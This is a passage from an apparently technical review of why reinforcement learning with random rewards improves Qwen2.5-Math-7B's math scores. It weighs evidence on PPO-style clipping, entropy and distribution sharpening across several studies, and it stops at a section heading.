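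Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens in the model's rollouts rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Code use also rose in the clipped run, and they suggest that the increase in token probability led to the increase in code use. However, average token probability can also rise if a model phrases its answers more consistently without changing its strategy, so the two increases may have had separate causes.

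They expect clipping to have the same kind of effect on every model, but to raise the score only if the behaviour it strengthens is good. Clipping doesn't select for accuracy, so a model whose most common approach is usually wrong should become more consistently wrong.

### Is the push large enough?

Chen and colleagues accept the reasoning about the upper limit but argue that the limit's effect is too small to matter. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings, clipping acted on about 0.1 per cent of tokens and never on more than 0.2 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, clipping affects about four tokens in a rollout of 4,096, the length they use in their calculations.

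They then split the training objective into its value without clipping and the correction that the upper limit makes. They prove that, for their settings, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times the size of the correction. They conclude from this that clipping doesn't provide a meaningful learning signal.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone, because the ratio compares the sizes of the two parts and ignores their signs. Under random rewards, the contributions from the unclipped part cancel over time, so a small push in a constant direction can outweigh a much larger one that keeps changing direction. Suppose clipping contributed a constant push one-seventeenth the size of a typical random step. Over 2,100 updates, it would move the model about 124 step lengths in that direction, while 2,400 random steps would typically move it only about 49.

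That calculation may overstate clipping's effect, because much of the correction may cancel too. A token above its upper limit can be part of a favoured phrase in one rollout and an odd one in the next, and the two may push the weights in unrelated directions. The proof also concerns the objective's value, whereas the weights are updated using its gradient. Settling the question theoretically would require the average gradient of the clipping correction, including its sign, over many batches. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues calculate this, so their disagreement rests largely on their results from training the model without clipping.

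## Does the gain disappear when clipping is removed?

If the gain from random rewards comes from clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should not improve on average when it trains without clipping. Shao and colleagues ran that experiment and found no average gain. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same settings and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Both papers appeared at major machine learning conferences in 2026 with the disagreement unresolved.

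Both teams saw some runs without clipping improve sharply, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain. They still disagree about whether clipping makes a gain more likely. This is hard to measure because runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the sampled answers and the coin-flip rewards, can end with very different scores.

### Three ways to switch clipping off

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from their random-reward runs in three ways:

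- They deleted the clipping operation from the loss and kept eight updates per batch.
- They raised the number of rollouts per update from 128 to 1,024, so that each batch produced a single update.
- They cut the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 8, which leaves 128 rollouts and again a single update.

Clipping has no effect when a batch has only one update. In runs of up to 650 steps, the model trained with clipping gained about 21 points in accuracy and wrote more code. None of the three setups without clipping reproduced this. Shao and colleagues then repeated each setup with several seeds for 200 steps, and average accuracy again rose only with clipping.

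When Shao and colleagues deleted clipping from the loss, individual runs varied widely and some seeds reached high accuracy, while the runs with altered batch sizes stayed within a narrow range. They suggest that groups of 16 rollouts give noisy gradients, and that without clipping to limit them, training may reinforce a useful pattern by accident.

The narrow range may also be due to the number of updates, as the researchers acknowledge. Over 200 training steps, the runs with altered batch sizes made 200 updates, while the other runs made 1,600. If every update moved the weights the same distance in a random direction, 1,600 updates would typically leave them about 40 times that distance from where they started, and 200 updates only about 14 times. The runs with fewer updates would therefore have varied less even if clipping were irrelevant.

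They also had less time to improve, since the standard run makes 200 updates in its first 25 steps. The 650-step runs are a better test, because 650 updates correspond to about 81 standard steps, and Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already improved significantly within 50 steps under every reward. But there appears to be only one of these longer runs per method. A fairer test would run for 2,400 steps with 8 prompts each, which would take the same 307,200 rollouts and 2,400 updates as a standard 300-step run.

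Deleting clipping from the loss avoids this problem but removes two effects at once. Under random rewards, clipping biases the average update and also restrains large changes. The wide spread between seeds could therefore come from the lost restraint and hide a modest difference in the average across seeds. A modified loss could separate the two effects by ignoring every token outside the clipping range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Positive and negative advantages would then cancel on average, as they do without clipping, but tokens outside the range would no longer add to the update.

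### RLOO and REBEL

Oertell and colleagues approached the question by changing the whole training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, with PPO, and with two methods that don't clip. One of these, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In RLOO, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

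The other method, REBEL, takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference between their rewards. When rewards are random, that difference averages zero, so over many pairs the best fit is to leave the model unchanged.

Both methods raised accuracy with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model on one seed and made it worse on another.

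Clipping could plausibly explain the contrast, since PPO and GRPO both use it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a less likely explanation, because random rewards remain interchangeable after it. But a rise on one seed and a fall on another look more like a larger random movement than a steady push towards useful habits.

The settings also limit what we can conclude from the flat curves about the original result. As Chen and colleagues point out, Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-7}$, a fifth of the rate Shao's team used. They also trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR, used smaller batches and cut rollouts off at 1,024 tokens. With steps a fifth as long, steady movement in one direction needs five times as many updates to cover the same distance, and a random walk needs 25 times as many. The RLOO curve might not stay flat at the higher learning rate.

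Oertell and colleagues expect average accuracy across seeds to stay flat because the average gradient is zero. This doesn't strictly follow, because accuracy isn't a linear function of the weights. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.12 (log-odds of −2). If noise raises the log-odds by 2 in half of the runs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the probability becomes 0.50 or 0.02, and the average rises to 0.26. For a problem that the model solves with probability 0.88, the same noise lowers the average to 0.74. Noise alone can raise or lower average accuracy, depending on where the model starts, so an average gain without clipping would be consistent with the proof that the average gradient is zero.

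### Runs that improved without clipping

Chen and colleagues used the same model, DeepScaleR problems, fair-coin rewards and learning rate as the original experiment. They ran the training several times without clipping and several times with clipping at the original limit, the usual 0.2. Validation accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping, and it declined in some of the runs with clipping.

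They also tried tighter limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. At each limit, some runs failed to improve. The successful ones converged to about 70 per cent, as successful runs did at other settings, which is close to the 70.8 per cent that Shao's team reached with clipping. Clipping evidently doesn't determine the score a successful run reaches, but it could still affect how many runs succeed.

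The tighter limits are a rough test of whether the gain depends on how much clipping occurs. A narrower range should make clipping happen more often and so strengthen any bias it introduces. If that bias caused the gain, runs at 0.1 should have improved more reliably than runs at 0.2. Some runs with tighter clipping still failed to improve, though those that did improve tended to vary less than with looser clipping.

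When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepScaleR with harder problems from past AIME contests, removing clipping again made little qualitative difference. Some runs improved and others got worse, and progress resembled a random walk both with and without clipping.

Clipping had a clearer effect on stability. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. The model improved both with and without clipping, so clipping was not the source of its gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly limits how far each update can move the model.

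An experiment with partly informative rewards also suggests that clipping can help when rewards are noisy. Gupta and Joshi describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained models without clipping on randomly flipped rewards. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline's score by about 6 points. Correct answers still earned more reward on average, so clipping may have helped by protecting a real signal from noise. That explanation can't apply to coin-flip rewards, which contain no signal about correctness.

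### How rarely clipping acts

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping affects too few tokens to matter. In their runs, it affected about 0.1 per cent of tokens, well below the rate they describe for other base models.

Clipping can have a consistent effect even at this low rate. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, it would affect about a thousand tokens. The effect depends on whether those tokens' contributions push the model in the same direction, which the activation rate doesn't measure.

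The bound that Chen and colleagues derive compares the raw, unclipped objective for a rollout of $L$ tokens, $N$, with the correction from the upper limit, $C^+$:

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t A, \qquad C^+ = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A$$

They treat the updates on a batch as one idealised update with step size $\eta$. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest probability the model gives any token, $p_+$ the share of tokens above the upper limit, and $M$ the largest possible advantage. The largest possible ratio after the update is then $R = e^{\eta/\pi_{\min}}$. At their settings, the bound takes this form:

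$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|C^+|} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}|A|\left(1-\dfrac{\eta^2}{8\pi_{\min}^2}\right)}{M\sqrt{2p_+R\,\phi(R)/L}\; +\; M\,(R-1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{p_+}}, \qquad \phi(R) = R\ln R - R + 1$$

They set $\eta$ to the learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and $\pi_{\min}$ to one in a million, which gives $R \approx 1.65$. With $p_+ = 0.001$, $L = 4{,}096$ and $M = 3.75$, the numerator is about 0.937 and the denominator about 0.0546, so the raw term is at least 17.15 times as large as the correction. (The largest advantage in a group of 16 is really $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, which lowers the result slightly to 16.6.)

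### Does a 17-to-1 ratio rule clipping out?

The bound compares absolute sizes, so it can't rule out a small push that keeps a constant direction while the much larger noise cancels.

The definition of the correction also leaves out the disputed feature, the one-sidedness that could make clipping push the model in a consistent direction. It applies the upper limit to positive and negative advantages alike, but GRPO clips above that limit only when the advantage is positive. The bound still holds for GRPO, because its actual correction can't be larger than the one in the formula. But if advantages are independent of the ratios, the correction in the formula averages zero, unlike GRPO's.

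If the ratio were exactly 17 and the push never changed direction, the accumulated push would equal the accumulated noise after $17^2 = 289$ updates, or about 36 batches of eight. This is only an illustration, because 17 is a lower bound. If the true ratio were 50, it would take 2,500 updates, slightly more than the 2,400 in a full run.

The number 17 depends on a questionable choice of step size. In the idealised update, $\eta$ directly controls how much a token's probability changes. The learning rate of an optimiser such as AdamW controls how far each weight moves, and small changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in a token's probability, so $\eta$ need not be close to the learning rate.

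With $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, the idealised update could push a token past the upper limit only if its probability were below about 1.4 in a million. A token with probability 0.02 would need a step roughly 15,000 times as large. Yet Chen and colleagues observed clipping on about one token in a thousand. A model sampling from its own distribution is unlikely to produce tokens below the 1.4-in-a-million threshold that often, so real updates probably changed token probabilities far more than the idealised one does.

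The bound is very sensitive to $\eta$. Doubling $\eta$ while keeping the other inputs fixed reduces the bound from 17 to about 4.6, and quadrupling $\eta$ takes it below 1, where it no longer guarantees that the raw term is larger than the correction. Because $\eta$ enters only through the ratio $\eta/\pi_{\min}$, halving $\pi_{\min}$ has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. The correction could still be small when the bound is weak, but the main evidence against the clipping explanation is then the runs without clipping.

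### Why the results might differ

All three teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their experiments differed in several ways. "Box instruction" below means telling the model to put its final answer in a box.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
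| Prompt | Qwen default, box instruction in the system prompt | — | verl default, with a box instruction |
| Framework | OpenRLHF's evaluation set-up | their own published code | verl |
| Updates per batch | 8, or 1 with altered batch sizes | — | more than 1 in the clipped runs |
| Seeds | several per setting | at least 2 for GRPO | 6 without clipping and 6 at each tighter limit |
| With clipping | consistent gains | GRPO rose on one seed and fell on another | some runs rose, others stalled or fell |
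| Without clipping | no average gain, but some seeds rose sharply | RLOO and REBEL stayed flat | accuracy often rose |

The prompt could explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues write that Shao's team left out the instruction to box the answer, but Shao and colleagues list it in their default system prompt. The two teams may instead have put the instruction in different places, and moving it can change the untrained model's score by 13.8 points. If the verl prompt has a similar effect, the teams' models behaved noticeably differently before training, and noise might shift one to the better behaviour more easily than the other.

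The two teams may also have used different numbers of rollouts per update. Both give the figure 128, which is the number of rollouts per update for Shao's team and the batch size for Chen and colleagues. If that batch size counts prompts, each of Chen's batches contained 2,048 rollouts. The number of updates per batch, which affects how often clipping acts, may then have differed too. Measuring how often clipping activated in Shao's runs would show whether it was equally rare there.

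The frameworks may also compute the old probabilities differently, which can put some ratios outside the clipping range before training has changed the model. None of these differences obviously explains why clipped runs improved consistently for one team and unevenly for the other, though chance might.

### How much can a few seeds show?

Six runs per setting can show that a gain is possible without clipping, but they give only weak evidence about whether clipping changes how often gains occur. For example, five of six runs might improve without clipping and only one of six with it. If clipping made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still arise about 8 per cent of the time.

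Results from random-reward training can vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 26.8 points across their eight OLMo 2 runs, which started at 13.5 per cent. Four finished between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, so the other four must have changed by less than six points on average, and almost none of the runs had a gain close to the mean. If each run has an even chance of a large gain, a team that trains with three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of seeing large gains in all three, and the same chance of seeing none.

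The outcome also varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. These runs used a different model and task, so they don't settle what clipping does to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they make it more plausible that two careful teams could get opposite impressions from a handful of runs.

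Small samples can mislead even when rewards are informative and differences between runs are modest. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that a method for filtering training prompts beat ordinary GRPO by about one percentage point over six seeds on Qwen3-1.7B, with a p-value of 0.033. The advantage vanished on eighteen new seeds. A gain of 20 points is much less likely to occur by chance than a gain of one, but the clipping dispute is about how often such gains occur with and without clipping, and estimating that difference takes many runs. If clipping raised the chance of a successful run from 50 to 80 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 39 runs with clipping and 39 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

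Clipping's effect on entropy, the variety of a model's answers, is easier to detect. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with different clipping limits. Averaged over three seeds, both the upper and the lower limit changed the model's entropy as their theory predicted. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping changes entropy, though they deny that it explains the gain in accuracy.

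## Does falling entropy explain the gain?

Clipping might raise scores indirectly, by lowering entropy during random-reward training. The model would then concentrate its probability on fewer outputs, and those outputs would more often be correct. Park and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the main effect of training on spurious rewards may be to reduce entropy, which then influences how the model reasons. Chen and colleagues accept that clipping lowers entropy, but not that lower entropy raises accuracy. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker than for the first.

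### How one update changes entropy

Chen and colleagues take the covariance formula for changes in entropy from Cui and colleagues, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out a derivation step by step. Let $z_a$ be the model's score, or logit, for option $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the option's probability. If an update changes the scores slightly, the change in entropy is

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\big(\log \pi(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)\,\Delta z_a = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

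The sum is a covariance because the average of $\log \pi(a)$ is $-\mathcal{H}$. Entropy falls if the update raises the scores of likely options more than those of unlikely ones.

The derivation then replaces $\Delta z_a$ with the change that training makes. In the natural policy gradient, an idealised version of the update, each score changes by the step size $\eta$ times the option's advantage. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the result for this case:

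$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

With an ordinary policy gradient, the model samples likely options more often, so their scores move further. In the formula, $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces the advantage $A(a)$.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and their advantages are +0.5 and −2. With logarithms to base 2, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.8, so a step of $\eta = 0.1$ should lower entropy by 0.080 bits. Applying the update exactly raises the likelier answer's probability to 0.837 and lowers entropy from 0.722 to 0.641 bits, a fall of 0.081.

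Tests of the formula on real models have given mixed results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in its size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the covariance generally correlated only weakly with the entropy change from one training step to the next. Changes over single steps fluctuate more, which may explain part of the difference. The same paper notes that the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, advantages may not change the scores as the formula requires.

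### Noise can change entropy without a preferred direction

Under random rewards the covariance is zero on average, but the formula includes only the part of the entropy change proportional to the step size. Chen and colleagues calculate the part proportional to the step size squared, for single-token answers and updates without clipping. That part is usually not zero, even when rewards are random.

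The reason is easiest to see when two answers are equally likely. A random update that favours either one makes their probabilities less equal. If the update shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.84 bits.

Random updates can instead increase entropy on average when one answer is much more likely than the other. If the likelier answer has probability 0.95, entropy starts at 0.29 bits. Raising the log-odds by 1 lowers entropy to 0.14 bits, while lowering the log-odds by 1 raises it to 0.54 bits, for an average of 0.34 bits. The average change in the log-odds is zero in both examples.

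For two answers with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the general result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{H}] \approx -\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2, \qquad \Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group, and entropy uses the natural logarithm. The main text of the paper gives a constant twice as large, but the derivation in its appendix supports the one used here. $\Phi$ is positive and expected entropy falls when the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.824, while above that $\Phi$ is negative and expected entropy rises. In simulations of unclipped GRPO, entropy grew only when the starting probabilities were skewed enough.

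A model's probabilities can therefore change even when the expected gradient is zero, and entropy can drift just as average accuracy can. But the entropy formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it gives no reason to expect accuracy to improve.

To see which case applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated $\Phi$ from 64 sampled answers to each of 500 training questions. It was negative for 358 of the questions, which suggests that entropy should usually rise without clipping. The estimate is rough because, with more than two possible answers, $\Phi$ depends on the logarithm of every answer's probability, and 64 samples will miss most of the very rare answers. The theorem also covers only one-token answers, whereas real answers contain hundreds of tokens.

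### The two clipping limits have opposite effects

Park and colleagues work out what clipping adds. Their result is easiest to read in terms of surprise, defined as $-\log \pi(a)$, which is large for unlikely tokens. Entropy is the average surprise over all tokens. When rewards are random and advantages are symmetric around zero, the change in entropy at one position in an answer is, to first order and up to a constant factor,

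$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx \eta\mu\Big[\,p_-\,(S_- - \mathcal{H})\; -\; p_+\,(S_+ - \mathcal{H})\Big]$$

Here $p_-$ is the probability that the current model picks a token whose ratio is below the lower clipping limit, and $S_-$ is the average surprise of those tokens. $p_+$ and $S_+$ are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit, and $\mu$ is again the average contribution of positive advantages.

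If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, the lower limit raises entropy by helping to restore probability to unlikely tokens that have lost it, and the upper limit reduces entropy by helping to take probability from unlikely tokens that have gained it.

The proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability. That token can't easily leave the clipping range, so any clipped tokens must be unlikely. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof for the ordinary policy gradient requires the dominant token to have a probability of at least about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and 86 per cent after 360 steps. The proof therefore applies to most positions, but not to those where no token dominates, which contribute much of the model's entropy. The evidence for those positions comes from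 experiments.

When the upper and lower limits are equally far from 1, the upper one should usually have the larger effect. Unlikely tokens reach it after a smaller shift in log-odds than they need to reach the lower one. A token at 1.2 times its old probability also contributes 1.5 times as much to $p_+$ as the same token at 0.8 times would contribute to $p_-$.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a bound that includes only the upper limit. They calculate that entropy must fall on average at their settings, assuming that the least likely token has a probability of one in ten million. But their 17-to-1 bound on the size of the clipping correction assumes a probability of one in a million, and it would be too weak to be useful at one in ten million.

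### Entropy during random-reward training

The training runs largely agree with the theory. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with coin-flip rewards, the model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured are also consistent with entropy falling under clipping. Without clipping, however, those probabilities stayed roughly constant, so the rise in entropy may depend on the set-up.

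Park and colleagues tested smaller models from three families: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model. They used groups of eight rollouts and made 16 updates per batch. Entropy fell in all three models when the upper and lower clipping limits were equal. The limits were 0.2 for Qwen and Llama and 0.1 for OLMo, which changed more slowly.

The kind of randomness made little difference. Entropy in the Qwen model also fell when the coin came up heads 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and when rewards were drawn from a bell curve. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model didn't remove the effects of the clipping limits.

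Changing the clipping limits could reverse the fall in entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit and kept the lower one at 0.2, entropy in the Qwen model rose under random rewards. Loosening the lower limit reduced entropy. The two limits also had opposite effects in the Llama model. An experimenter can therefore make a model's outputs more or less varied under random rewards by changing only the limits.

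These results suggest that lower entropy is not enough to raise accuracy. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, yet most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues trained on random rewards did not improve. The comparison is indirect because Park and colleagues, who measured entropy, used different models and training problems. They also did not report accuracy for their random-reward runs, so we don't know whether any of their models improved as entropy fell. A more direct test would use their method to adjust the clipping limits until entropy stays level during random-reward training, then check whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gains about 20 points.

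### Training a model to be more confident

Other researchers have lowered entropy deliberately, without using rewards for correct answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained models to reduce the average entropy of the next-token probabilities across their own answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

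Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The experiment used a single problem and only ten training steps. The loss doesn't use correct answers, but choosing the problem required them, because the selection favored problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent, a larger gain than Shao and colleagues obtained from random rewards. The model also improved outside mathematics, from 48.9 to 65.1 per cent on programming problems and from 1.0 to 17.4 per cent on logic puzzles. Other models gained much less. The next table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were calculated from its individual scores.

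| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.3 | 56.0 | +24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 37.3 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 44.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.3 | +0.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo model | 44.1 | 39.1 | −5.0 |

The SimpleRL-Zoo model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on correct rewards. Random rewards produced a similar pattern, also helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B most and doing little for several Llama models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the original model's reasoning ability limits how much it can gain.

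These results probably overstate the typical benefit. Gao and colleagues report peak scores, and they chose a sampling temperature for training partly because it produced higher peaks. Changing only the random seed could change the average score by a factor of two. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also started with a low score of the kind that a better prompt can raise without training, so part of its gain may reflect ability the model already had.

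Accuracy did not keep improving as entropy fell. Averaged over 16 seeds, it peaked at around step 10 and then declined, although entropy on the training problem kept falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence and describe entropy minimisation as a way of reshaping a model's existing probabilities rather than a way of learning.

They also found that entropy minimisation changes a model differently from reinforcement learning with correct rewards. Raising the sampling temperature in testing, which makes unlikely tokens more common, reduced accuracy after entropy minimisation, whereas models trained on correct rewards often did better at higher temperatures. Reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation raised accuracy, but entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily reduced it.

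*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) offers broader evidence that confidence can help. It uses a model's own confidence as the reward and reports gains across several model families and sizes, on benchmarks that include grade-school mathematics, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The gains were especially large for the Qwen2.5-Math models because they started at or near zero, often failing to follow the instructions. Models that already followed instructions well also improved. Accuracy was most closely related to confidence in the last few tokens of an answer, which suggests that confidence about the final result matters more than confidence about the wording throughout. Chen and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues, who also found gains from minimising entropy directly and argue that greater confidence brings out reasoning ability the model already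 has.

These experiments show that training for low entropy can raise accuracy, at least for a while and in some models. They are weaker evidence about random rewards. Entropy minimisation trains the model to be more confident at every sampled position, and Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times that of Shao and colleagues. Clipping lowers entropy more indirectly, while the model also drifts at random. The same reduction in entropy might therefore have different effects in the two cases.

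### Accuracy can rise while entropy rises

Falling entropy can't be necessary for the gain. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR without clipping, its accuracy often improved while its entropy rose. They conclude that entropy and performance have no direct causal relationship.

The unclipped runs show that accuracy can improve for some reason other than falling entropy, but falling entropy could still have contributed to the gain in the clipped runs. Average entropy also doesn't separate variety in wording from variety in final answers. A model that always gives the same answer but words it in two equally likely ways has one bit more entropy than a model that always gives that answer in the same words, and both are equally accurate. Overall entropy could therefore rise because the wording varies more, even as the model settles on fewer final answers.

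Experiments with correct rewards give mixed evidence about the link. Chen and colleagues describe a relationship that Cui and colleagues fitted to many training runs, in which $R$ is the model's performance and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b, \qquad a > 0$$

According to this formula, performance improves as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy is zero. Yet Cui and colleagues also improved results by slowing the fall. Their method limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training framework verl, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2 per cent over several benchmarks with one version of the method and 45.8 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The gain on each of the two AIME sets was about 15 points.

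These findings are compatible if a model's answers can become too similar too early. Training with correct rewards reinforces the better answers among those the model tries, so entropy falls as accuracy improves. Once the model gives nearly the same answer every time, there are few better alternatives left to reinforce. Random rewards don't distinguish better answers from worse ones at any level of entropy, so a relationship fitted to training with correct rewards is a poor guide to what falling entropy does when rewards are random.

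Park and colleagues varied entropy more directly by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on correct rewards with 15 combinations of clipping limits. The average accuracy of the model's answers showed no clear trend with entropy. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit barely changed average accuracy over four benchmarks, which was 38.2 per cent without the limit and 38.0 per cent with it. Both results suggest that clipping limits can change entropy considerably with little effect on average accuracy.

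### When confidence entrenches mistakes

Concentrating probability on the outputs a model already prefers can help or hurt, depending on what those outputs are. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token solution has a 0.05 per cent chance of being a slip that ruins the answer. If greater confidence halves that chance, the model's probability of avoiding every slip rises from about 61 to 78 per cent. But suppose the model chooses the wrong method for a problem 70 per cent of the time. If greater confidence raises that to 90 per cent, its chance of choosing a sound method falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

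Chen and colleagues also distinguish a strong model on easy problems, which already puts most of its probability on correct reasoning, from a weaker model on hard problems. In their random-reward runs on past AIME problems, the weaker model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With clipping, its entropy fell, but its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data with little meaningful improvement. In one run they show in detail, accuracy declined as the model became more confident.

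Two stronger models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Alibaba's larger reasoning model QwQ-32B, did better on the same problems, improving steadily early in training. This supports the idea that concentration helps models that are already likely to be right. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because the stronger models could write answers of up to 8,192 tokens, about twice as long as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's context window allows.

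Removing clipping on the AIME problems made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy rise, but its accuracy remained as erratic as it was with clipping. In one of the runs that improved, accuracy and entropy rose together. Falling entropy therefore can't be the only reason the clipped runs failed to make progress. The difficulty of the problems seems to have mattered more than whether the model became more or less confident.

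## Can a model improve by concentrating on answers it already favours?

Distribution sharpening moves probability towards outputs that are already likely under the model. This is more specific than a fall in entropy, which doesn't show which outputs have gained probability. Sharpening requires no information about which answers are correct, so it is an obvious candidate for what random rewards do to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

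### Raising each answer to a power

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, make the idea precise with the power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete answer to an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 2$, an answer that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As $\alpha$ grows, nearly all the probability ends up on the most likely answer.

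Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. It is wrong 60 per cent of the time, although the correct answer is its favourite. At $\alpha = 2$, the correct answer's probability rises to

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 0.73$$

On another problem, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The same operation now makes the model worse:

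$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.38} \approx 0.24$$

Squaring helps when the correct answer's initial probability $p$ is greater than $\sum_a q(a)^2$, where $q(a)$ is the initial probability of each answer $a$. That sum is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, which is 0.22 in the first example and 0.38 in the second.

Sharpening can make the correct answer more likely even when a wrong answer is the favourite. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.35 and seven others have 0.05 each. At $\alpha = 2$ the correct answer rises to 0.39, because the seven unlikely answers lose most of their probability. By $\alpha = 6$ it has fallen to 0.28, because the leading wrong answer has risen to 0.72. Mild sharpening can therefore raise accuracy even when stronger sharpening would lower it.

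Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the general condition as a covariance. With $r = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy changes with the exponent at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r,\ \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

Further sharpening helps as long as correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones under the current, already sharpened distribution.

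In these formulas an answer is the whole text of a solution, and different texts can reach the same result. Suppose ten different solutions, each with probability 0.06, reach the correct result, while a single wrong solution has probability 0.4. The model is right 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many samples would almost always be right. Squaring the probabilities of the texts cuts the model's accuracy to about 18 per cent.

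### Why lowering the temperature is different

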